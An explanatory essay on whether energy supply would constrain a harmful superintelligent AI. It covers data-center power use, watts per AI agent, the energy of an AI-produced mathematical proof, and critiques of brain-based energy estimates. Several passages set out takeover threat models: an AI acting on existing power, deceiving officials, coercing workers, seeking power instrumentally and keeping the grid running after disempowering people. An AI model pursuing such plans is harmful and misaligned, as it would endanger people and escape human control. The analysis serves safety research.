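# Energy supply as a limit on a harmful superintelligent AI

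## How AI gets its electricity and what is in dispute

A superintelligent AI is an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Like today's AI systems, it would run on computer chips, most of them in data centers (large buildings full of servers), and the chips can't run without electricity. Power plants and transmission lines take far longer to build than software takes to write or copy. Some people therefore think energy supply would limit what a superintelligent AI with harmful aims could do, while others think the limit would take effect too late to matter. If electricity does impose a long delay, people would have time to notice a hostile system and respond, but otherwise they would need other protection.

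### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so it can be measured in watt-hours. A microwave oven draws about 1,000 watts, or one kilowatt, so running it for an hour uses about one kilowatt-hour. An AI chip at full load draws about as much power as the microwave, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The average American household uses around 29 kilowatt-hours a day (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026), which is an average of 1.2 kilowatts. A chip running at full load therefore uses a little less electricity than a household, not counting cooling.

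A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. One gigawatt supplied for an hour is a gigawatt-hour, and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant supply of one gigawatt delivers 8.76 TWh annually.

Power limits how many chips an AI can run at once, while energy determines how long a battery or fuel store lasts, or how long a fixed job takes on a given supply. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a large model that xAI released in 2025, took about 0.31 TWh, as cited in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). A one-gigawatt supply would deliver that much in 13 days, and a 100-megawatt supply in a little over four months.

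### From the power plant to the chip

Most power plants spin a generator using wind, falling water, hot gas, or steam made by burning coal or splitting uranium. Solar panels convert sunlight to current with no moving parts. A transformer at the plant then raises the voltage for transmission. The power a line carries is its voltage times its current, while the energy it loses as heat grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line can therefore carry the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the heat loss. This is why long-distance transmission lines run at hundreds of thousands of volts.

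At the other end, a substation lowers the voltage again, using a fenced yard of transformers, switches and circuit breakers. A very large data center often has its own substation. Equipment inside the building lowers the voltage further, until the current reaches the chips at around one volt. Nearly all of the electricity then turns into heat. In modern data centers, Ostrovsky explains, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates to draw heat from the servers, then passes the heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Pumps and chillers need electricity too, and chips that lose their cooling soon have to slow down or shut off.

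Power lines store almost no energy, so generators must supply at every moment what users consume plus what the lines lose. When demand exceeds supply, the energy of the spinning generators makes up the difference. They slow slightly, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second in North America, or 50 in Europe. Control systems respond by raising output at other plants or drawing on batteries. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic switches cut off whole districts to save the rest of the grid. Generators also disconnect to avoid damage, which can turn the shortage into a blackout.

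AI data centers are difficult for such a system to supply because their demand changes so quickly. Server load in an AI data center repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency thinks data centers could hold 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030, in large part to smooth those swings. Some developers don't want to wait for a grid connection and are turning to on-site generation, meaning power plants beside the data center that supply it directly. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand. The spare capacity is needed because a site without a grid connection can't draw on other power plants when a turbine fails.

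### How much electricity AI uses now

Published power figures for data centers mix IT power, which is what the computing hardware needs, with total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) calculates total facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power, so the whole facility would need roughly 1,240 MW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI chips take about 40% of a data center's total power. The remaining IT power goes to other processors, memory and networking.

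The largest operating site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,246 MW, compared with average demand of about 800 MW for the city of San Diego. As recently as November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 was 946 MW, which ranked it second to New Carlisle. The increase could reflect new capacity or a better estimate. These numbers come largely from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about a fifth of them are probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

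Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then multiplied by 2.5 to include everything else in the data center, since chips account for 40% of the total power. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time.

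The 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks have 20.4 GW of total facility capacity. In September 2026, when the list had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute (the computing capacity of the chips available to AI), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If power is distributed in about the same way as compute, the world total is now around 45 GW. If data center power needs roughly double each year, as Ostrovsky observes, the total would be nearer 60 GW at the end of 2026. Both estimates are rough, but 45 to 60 GW is a better guess for today than 30 GW.

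The world generated about 31,800 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 3,600 GW, according to Ember data reported by Our World in Data. US generation averages roughly 500 GW. AI running at full capacity would need between 1% and 2% of the world's electricity. Actual use is lower because large AI data centers typically average 60% to 80% of capacity. Our World in Data estimates that AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh worldwide in 2025, an average of under 18 GW, or about 0.5% of world generation. Those in the United States probably use around 2% of the country's electricity. The gap between capacity and use is just as large for data centers of all kinds. *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a Gartner forecast of 132 GW of peak demand in 2026 but only 565 TWh of consumption, an average of 64 GW.

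World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025 and should grow by 3.6% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). That increase is over 1,000 TWh, more than six times what AI-focused data centers used in 2025. But data centers of all kinds use a large share of the electricity in some places, including more than a fifth in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

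A harmful AI would start with less than the world's whole fleet, perhaps with one company's. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, according to company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company will have about 10 GW by December 2027, which would be only 0.8% of US generating capacity.

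### What the two sides claim

The argument for energy as a limit is that a more capable AI, or more copies of it, needs more chips, and more chips need more power. Each new gigawatt requires turbines or solar farms, transformers, power lines, land and permits. On this view, the AI's reach can grow only as fast as construction, which takes years, so it cannot overrun anyone quickly. There is evidence for the middle steps of this argument. The IEA describes tightening bottlenecks in energy equipment, a 70% surge in gas turbine orders in 2025, and planning systems strained by many data center applications.

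The other side accepts most of that but denies that it settles the matter. AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, and a superintelligent AI could use some of that supply for harm without building anything first. Stealing passwords, deceiving officials and designing a pathogen are mostly mental work. If such plans also needed physical work, an AI could hire, trick or coerce existing workers and factory owners. On this view, the years it takes to build a power plant matter only if the plan needs that plant's electricity.

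Much of the disagreement is about how much capable thinking a gigawatt supports, and whether an AI would need more electricity than it has now to do serious harm. Chips are also a limit, because an AI that diverted a city's electricity to a data center would gain nothing unless the data center had idle chips to use it. An AI confined to existing hardware could use at most the 45 to 60 GW that the world's AI chips can draw. The other roughly 3,500 GW on the world's grids matters mainly for running other machines.

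"Harmful plans" also covers a wide range, from a single mass-casualty attack that leaves the survivors in charge to a lasting loss of human control. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) splits that loss into forms that people often confuse. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to get food and shelter and to build decent lives. Disenfranchisement ends humanity's say in where civilization goes, which could raise the risk of extinction because many decisions now rest with people who want humanity to survive.

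Bales also gives a reason an AI might want electricity. Technologies for generating energy, like money, help with almost any goal, so a system pursuing a goal has a reason to acquire them. But Bales considers this argument far from decisive, doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably, and finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong AI systems. Whether an AI would have harmful aims is a separate question from whether limited electricity would stop it.

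### Three tasks

The dispute gets easier to handle once it is clear which job the electricity has to do.

**Acting on present power** means carrying out a plan with existing chips, power plants and power lines while people still operate them. An AI that a company already runs has electricity without needing new permits or construction. What it can do depends mainly on how many chips it can use and how long it can use them before someone intervenes.

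Keeping that power running becomes a problem when people stop cooperating, or when the AI's attack has killed or scattered them. Gas plants need a constant flow of fuel, the grid needs balancing, and equipment breaks. Even if the attack succeeded, the AI could lose its electricity some time later. To avoid that, it would need either human workers under its control or self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without human labor.

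**Expanding** means obtaining more electricity than today's supply, which requires new plants, new lines, and new chips to use the power. The argument that slow construction would limit a harmful AI is strongest here, but it has little force if an attack needs only the power already available.

How much electricity a harmful AI would need, and for how long, depends on its plan. A mass-casualty attack might need only the present supply for weeks or months. Permanently disenfranchising humanity would take electricity for decades, so people or machines would have to keep the grid running. Transforming the planet's industry would require an enormous expansion of the electricity supply.

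### Legal, industrial and physical limits

A forecast such as "a new gigawatt takes five years" can reflect several unstated causes of delay, some of which would slow a superintelligent AI more than others.

Legal limits are permits, environmental reviews, grid connection rules and contracts. They bind a company that builds openly, and therefore also an AI that works through such a company and wants to stay unnoticed. A government can waive them in an emergency, and an AI that had already displaced the government could ignore them. Industrial limits come from what factories, ships and skilled workers can make and deliver in a year. An AI that ignored the law would still face these limits, such as the supply of transformers. More factories or better methods can loosen them, but the factories have to be built first. Physical limits are set by nature, such as how much sunlight falls on a square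 meter, how much energy a kilogram of fuel contains and how fast a site can shed its heat. They hold for every actor, however intelligent, though a better machine may get closer to them.

The gap between these limits can be wide. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, while other developers waited for grid connections. xAI still had to get the turbines from a manufacturer. A builder who ignored every permit would save months or years of paperwork but would still have to wait for turbines like everyone else.

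## How much electricity machine thinking takes

The number of AI systems that a gigawatt can run depends on how much power each one needs, which can be estimated fairly well for present language models. These models write text one token at a time, and a token is on average a little shorter than a word. The energy per token is the power that a group of chips draws divided by the number of tokens it produces each second. Multiplying that energy by the number of tokens one copy writes each second gives the power per copy.

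### Tokens from a rack of chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's newest AI chips could produce. It covers 27,000 racks of GB200 chips and 21,000 racks of GB300 chips, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A rack is a cabinet of 72 linked chips. Together, these racks made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In May 2026 it was the most capable open model on Epoch's index, with a score close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025.

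Inference, or running a trained model, has two stages. The chips first process the whole input in parallel, which can go only as fast as their arithmetic. They then generate the output one token at a time. For each token they must fetch the model's weights from memory, about 500 gigabytes, plus stored results from processing the text so far, and this fetching takes longer than the arithmetic.

Reading the model's weights from memory once can serve hundreds of users. A copy running alone on a rack therefore leaves most of the hardware's capacity unused, and running many copies together takes much less electricity per copy. But each user's text also needs its own stored data, which grows with the length of the text, so long texts take far more electricity than short ones.

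After checking its calculation against 111 real test runs of a closely related model, Epoch lowered its estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. All the racks together could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The total falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for coding agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps), and to 500 million with 128,000.

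Epoch also assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second, about the speed of the leading commercial models. At that speed, the racks could sustain about 570 million continuous streams of text with short inputs, or 14 million with the longest.

### Watts per stream

A GB200 chip draws 1.87 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other processors, networking and cooling, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. That is about 135 kilowatts per rack. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kilowatts for the newer chip, or 153 kilowatts per rack. All 48,000 racks would then draw 6.8 gigawatts, or 12 watts per stream with short inputs (about the power of an LED light bulb), 40 watts with medium inputs and 480 watts with the longest.

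These figures may be somewhat low. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server* reports a rating of 132 kilowatts for the rack alone, which leaves only 3 of the 135 kilowatts for cooling. If the chips take only 40% of a data center's power, as Epoch AI assumed for the world total, the same racks would need about 11 GW and the range would be 20 to 780 watts.

Epoch's figure for long inputs probably overstates how much electricity a working agent needs. Epoch treats every request as a new one, so the chips read 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write. An agent that keeps its notes from one step to the next avoids much of that reading.

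All of this applies to full racks. Kimi K2.6 needs at least three GB200 chips just to hold the model, and together they draw 5.6 kilowatts even if they serve a single user.

### Streams and workers

A stream is only a rate of writing, so these numbers don't mean 570 million artificial employees. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend $300 a day on tokens, which Epoch AI calculates would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. That is the output of eight streams running day and night to assist one engineer. Meta employees average around a million output tokens a day, or a third of a stream.

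Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens to workers by comparing the tokens that AIs process in a day with the number that a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. The count holds only for tasks that AI can already do. Running another million streams of a model won't help with a task it fails every time, but will help a great deal if it succeeds once in a million tries and a computer can check the answers. By October 2026 Epoch AI thought that the buildout of AI computing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and was asking whether there would be enough work for them.

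AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second. A stream of 35 tokens a second is about 26 words a second, so by that measure the machine thinks two or three times as fast as a person, and it does so around the clock.

A superintelligent AI might also need much more computation per token than Kimi K2.6. The best commercial models already need more. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for output from GPT-5.5, its leading model in April 2026, as Moonshot charges for output from Kimi. Epoch guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells near cost. If so, GPT-5.5 uses roughly four times as much computation per token. Nobody knows the figure for a superintelligent AI, but the effect of a figure 100 or 1,000 times Kimi's is easy to work out.

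| Input per request | Streams on 48,000 racks | Power per stream | At 100 times the compute | At 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 570 million | 12 W | 1.2 kW | 12 kW |
| 25,000 tokens | 170 million | 40 W | 4 kW | 40 kW |
| 128,000 tokens | 14 million | 480 W | 48 kW | 480 kW |

At 1,000 times the compute, one gigawatt would run 84,000 streams with short inputs or about 2,100 with the longest inputs. AI 2027 forecasts far greater efficiency. It predicts that at the end of 2027 the leading company will use 6% of its computing resources to run a million superintelligent copies, each at 50 times human speed. With about 10 GW for all its computing, the company would use 600 watts per copy. The forecast depends on large improvements in algorithms before then.

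### The energy behind the Navier–Stokes proof

One case gives some idea of where current systems fall in this range. In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a roughly 90-year-old question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its result 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote about 130 billion output tokens.

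That is an average of 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 per agent, close to Epoch's figure of 35. A single GB200 rack could generate tokens that fast if it ran Kimi K2.6 on short requests. OpenAI's model was surely more demanding to run, and the agents probably worked with long texts, since they read documents, ran code and sent each other 2.7 million messages.

OpenAI's account gives no energy figure, so it has to be estimated from how much power the chips draw, how much text each agent had in view and how much computing the model needs per token. SemiAnalysis's figures for Blackwell racks are a reasonable guess for the power draw. Prices give a clue to the computing per token. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per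 million tokens. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million. If half of OpenAI's price is profit, Astra takes about six times as much computing per token as Kimi. The unreleased model was more capable than Astra and may have needed more computing per token.

| Estimate | Compute per token | Input per request | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Same as Kimi K2.6 | 25,000 tokens | 0.04 GWh | 0.5 MW |
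| Middle | 6 times Kimi K2.6 | 128,000 tokens | 3 GWh | 34 MW |
| High | 100 times Kimi K2.6 | 128,000 tokens | 49 GWh | 560 MW |

The middle estimate works out to 3.4 kilowatts per agent, about as much as three American households use. The price of the tokens provides a rough check on this estimate. At Astra's price, 130 billion tokens cost $6.5 million, which would rent 1.6 million GB200 chip-hours at SemiAnalysis's retail rate of $4 an hour. Running the chips for that long would use 3 GWh. The check isn't fully independent of the estimate because both use Astra's price, but it doesn't require an assumption about the length of the texts.

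The middle estimate is under 2% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the high estimate is about 30%. These figures leave out the 17 hours GPT-6 Astra spent turning the proof into a form a computer could check, and the agents OpenAI had working on other problems. They also leave out training, which takes much more electricity. Training Grok 4, for example, took about a hundred times the middle estimate.

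A smaller result from the same week took even less electricity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. At 3.4 kilowatts each, they would have used 17 megawatt-hours, as much as an average American household uses in 19 months.

### The argument from brain simulation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argued in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that the energy required makes superintelligence nearly impossible with present kinds of computer. They based this on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate ten million neurons and needed more than eight hours for each second of brain activity, making it about 30,000 times slower than a living brain.

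A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons as the simulation, and a human brain has 1,000 times as many as a mouse. Scaling up gives 2.7 GW for a human brain, still running at the slow pace. Stiefel and Coggan put the power of a real brain at 12 watts and concluded that it is 900 million times as efficient as a computer. They then multiplied by 30,000 to correct for the slowness, which gave a ratio of 27 trillion. Their formula for a superintelligent AI is:

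power needed = power of one brain × *f* × *G* × *s*

Here *f* is the efficiency ratio of 27 trillion, *G* is the number of human brains the AI has to outdo, and *s* is the margin by which it outdoes them. The margin is set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. To outdo one person, the AI would need 970,000 GW, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To outdo all eight billion people together, it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, tens of millions of times the sunlight that strikes the Earth.

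The arithmetic contains an error, since 2.7 GW divided by 12 watts is 225 million, not 900 million. Correcting it lowers the figure for one person to about 240,000 GW, which is still 200 times US capacity, so the error doesn't matter much to the argument.

More importantly, they concede elsewhere that a system which copied what a brain does, without its exact biology, might be 1,000 times more efficient. They say this would reduce the problem without solving it, but a thousandth of their own lower figure is 970 GW, which is less than the 1,200 GW of US capacity they compare it with. Correcting the slip reduces it to 240 GW. That would be an enormous amount of power for one mind, but a large country could supply it.

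The conclusion follows only if equal intelligence requires equal computation, and if the computation used by a detailed biological simulation is a fair measure of that amount. Stiefel and Coggan compare the problem to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether a car or an ox does it. But Blue Brain's energy use corresponds to the energy needed to model the ox's muscles cell by cell, which may have little to do with the energy needed to move a cart.

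*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) illustrates the difference between doing a calculation and simulating the hardware that does it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. The simulation gives the same answer but is orders of magnitude slower. Byrnes also mentions the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor generally ran at 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate the console well enough to play its games, but a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC.

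By Stiefel and Coggan's numbers, matching one human brain would take about 320,000 GW. Language models, which don't simulate neurons in any biological sense, provide a direct test of that figure. The Navier–Stokes agents probably drew a few kilowatts each, roughly 100 billion times less, and together they solved a problem that mathematicians had not solved.

I don't think we can learn much from Stiefel and Coggan's estimate about systems that aren't brain simulations. They could reply that mathematics is a narrow field, since they exclude success in limited domains as evidence of human-level intelligence. They also wrote in 2023 that even building a footpath takes more computational performance than any advanced AI system had, and handling physical objects may turn out to be harder for machines than proving theorems. But their argument was supposed to apply to high-level thinking in general,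 which clearly includes research mathematics, and many harmful plans would require that kind of work.

### The argument from the brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thinking on that much power. How close computer chips can come is disputed. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate assumes that people have already found the right algorithm and spent a few years improving it. The PC's graphics processor (GPU), Nvidia's RTX 4090, draws up to 450 watts.

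Byrnes estimates the brain's computation from its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals another. Each synapse passes a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. If one arithmetic operation can stand in for one signal, the brain does at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. The RTX 4090 graphics card can do 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound, because a program that used the brain's methods without imitating its neurons might need far fewer operations.

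Present models need a similar amount of computation. By Epoch's formula, Kimi K2.6 uses about 64 billion operations per token, excluding the extra operations for long texts. A stream with short inputs reads eight tokens for each one it writes, so it needs about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, a fifth of Byrnes's bound.

Memory is the weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which the RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second. In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind near the new limit wouldn't fit on it, but Byrnes kept the original odds.

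Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about brain efficiency, thinks matching the brain would take much more hardware. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* puts the brain's memory capacity at about 10 terabytes, 100 times what a high-end GPU of the time could hold. Cannell accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ signals a second but thinks a GPU would need perhaps 10¹⁶ operations a second to reproduce them, because only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, while GPUs are built to multiply full grids of numbers, zeros included. GPUs also fetch data from memory about 1,000 times more slowly than they do arithmetic. On these figures, about 10 GPUs could do the arithmetic needed to match a brain, but it would take 100 to hold the data and 100 to fetch it fast enough.

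Cannell also objected to a draft of Byrnes's post, saying that compressed memories take more computation to use. Byrnes replied that the brain's language areas seem to use about ten times as much computation per thought as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. If the brain used its extra storage to save on computation, one would expect it to use less than GPT-3. The comparison treats one pass through GPT-3 as a thought, which is a loose analogy.

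A GB200 rack draws 135 kilowatts and has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for one brain by Cannell's figures. If many copies shared the same weights, the limit would be computing speed rather than memory, and each chip could in theory run one copy on about 1.9 kilowatts. But copies that kept learning separately would soon have different weights and could no longer share them. A gigawatt would support about 7,400 minds at 135 kilowatts each, 500,000 at 1.9 kilowatts, or 2.2 million at 450 watts, the draw of Byrnes's gaming card.

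Epoch's results support Cannell's point that chips spend much of their time waiting for memory while writing. They also give some support to Byrnes, since Kimi K2.6 takes up half a terabyte, a twentieth of Cannell's figure for the brain, and is already useful for a wide range of skilled work. Neither result settles how much hardware a human-level mind needs, let alone a superintelligent one.

### The Landauer limit

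Stiefel and Coggan write that the "basic thermodynamics of computation" makes an AI takeover highly unlikely, but their numbers come from a particular supercomputer, not from thermodynamics. The physical limit they allude to is much lower. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

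A GB200 chip at full speed uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation at its lowest precision, some 65 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. The brain uses about the same amount for each signal across a synapse, if it sends 10¹⁴ signals a second on 20 watts. The true gap is smaller in both cases, because one operation can erase many bits and a reliable circuit needs more than the theoretical minimum for each bit.

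Researchers also disagree about how much less energy machine thinking could take. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, and that a machine could therefore do far better. Cannell answers that a millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) per signal, too little for an ordinary circuit to work reliably. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less, but Cannell expects them to be larger, slower, more prone to errors or dependent on exotic materials.

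Byrnes doubts that we can learn much about the brain from the limit. A nerve fiber uses energy along its whole length to carry a signal, but carrying a signal erases no information, so the brain's power use is a poor measure of how much computation it does.

Even if the practical minimum were 100 times Cannell's one electronvolt, today's chips would still use about 10,000 times more energy per operation than necessary. The number of minds a gigawatt can run at present therefore depends on the design of the chips and the models, and above all on how much data the chips have to move, rather than on the Landauer limit.

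## Getting more capability from the same electricity

An AI with a fixed supply of electricity can still run more copies of itself or become more capable. Its operators, or the AI itself, can install chips that do more computing per watt, find ways to run models with less computing, or find better ways to train them. Companies are making fast progress on all three. But several of the best-known growth rates also include gains from newly built data centers, so they overstate what a site could gain on a fixed supply.

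### More efficient chips

Engineers usually measure a chip's energy efficiency in arithmetic operations per second per watt. By this measure, the leading AI chips have improved by about 40% a year, doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a slower rate of 26% a year, or doubling every three years, for the graphics processors used in machine learning.

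Memory speed is the main limit on writing text, so a chip with faster memory can serve more users per watt even if its arithmetic is no more efficient. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes this into account by replaying the recorded work of real coding agents, adding more agents until they run too slowly, and dividing the number of agents by the power the chips draw. Forkast reports that a rack of GB300 chips ran 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each. That is 11 watts per agent for the chips alone, and about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, a chip from Nvidia's previous generation.

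Better hardware explains only part of that gain. Nvidia tuned the GB300's software for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and thinks the H200 may have more room for improvement. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of test. Nvidia reports that its next chip, Vera Rubin, has up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt when each user gets 160 tokens a second. An older chip can serve only a few users at that speed, which makes the ratio very large. On the industry benchmark MLPerf, Vera Rubin was only 95% faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), and that result compares speed, not speed per watt.

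Figures for all the world's AI chips depend less on the choice of test. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure is higher because it also reflects the speed of memory and of the links between chips.

Both figures are based on chip sales, so they include chips that went into new data centers with new power supplies. If the power available to AI data centers doubled over that year, which was roughly the trend, then agent capacity per watt grew about 2.3 times and computing per watt about 1.3 times. The computing figure falls between Epoch's two estimates of chip efficiency, which suggests that the doubling is about right. In an earlier Epoch AI dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, performance grew 2.5 times a year while power needs doubled,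 so performance per watt rose by a similar 25% a year.

### Cheaper ways to run a model

Better software can also get more work out of the chips a site already has. One method, chunked prefill, keeps both the chips' arithmetic units and their memory busy by starting to process the next batch of requests while the chips are still generating answers to the current one.

Another method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next several tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes about as long as writing a single token. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up reading. Most major providers probably use it already, so it offers no further gains.

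More such gains seem possible. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimization system, Maxwell, rewrote the software that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's B200 chips. With no change to the chips, peak output was three times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for the same job, and the B200s beat every comparable published result for the newer GB300.

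Larger savings come from new models that match the ability of older ones with much less computing. The best evidence for this is falling prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

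Prices are an imperfect guide to energy use. A company can charge more while it is the only one offering a new ability, and competition then lowers the price without saving electricity. This may be why Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls 75-fold per year at first but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. Companies may also sell at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score falls five- to tenfold per year for the best models. It attributes about a threefold gain per year to better algorithms, after using open models to reduce the effect of competition and adjusting for falling hardware prices.

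Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu's quality-adjusted index of listed prices for more than 3,000 models fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The estimates probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu follows prices across the market. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of its size.

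Zhu also finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because newer models write many more tokens as they reason. Efficiency is still improving, but users have put the gains into longer reasoning, which produces better answers. An AI with a fixed power supply would likewise have to choose between running more copies and letting each one reason for longer.

### Better training methods

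The electricity needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. If that trend held for three years, a one-gigawatt supply could train a model as good as Grok 4 in about 14 hours on the same chips, instead of 13 days.

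Some of this progress may depend on having more computing each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main inventions of that period on small models. Together with smaller inventions described by other researchers, these explained less than a 100-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the earlier work. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing used, so a company whose computing stopped growing would keep its existing gains but miss those that appear only at larger scales.

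A better training method often produces a small model that performs as well as a large one. The small model costs less both to train and to run, so the savings in training and the fall in prices partly reflect the same improvement.

### Which rates can be combined

| Measure | Change per year | Includes better chips | Includes new power | Includes better software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per watt, leading chips | 1.4× | Yes | No | No |
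| World AI computing capacity | 2.6× | Yes | Yes | No |
| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | Falls 13× | Yes | No | Yes, along with changes in profit |
| Efficiency of algorithms alone | 3× | No | No | Yes |

For a site on a fixed power supply, one can safely multiply the gain in work per watt from new chips by the gain from software alone. Multiplying 4.6 by 1.4 would count better chips twice. Multiplying 4.6 by 13 would do the same, and would also count power the site doesn't have.

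### One gigawatt for three years

Suppose a data center stays at one gigawatt for three years, and its useful output is the amount of work that a model of fixed ability can do there. If chips and software each improve at a constant rate, the change in output is:

(yearly gain from chips × yearly gain from software)³

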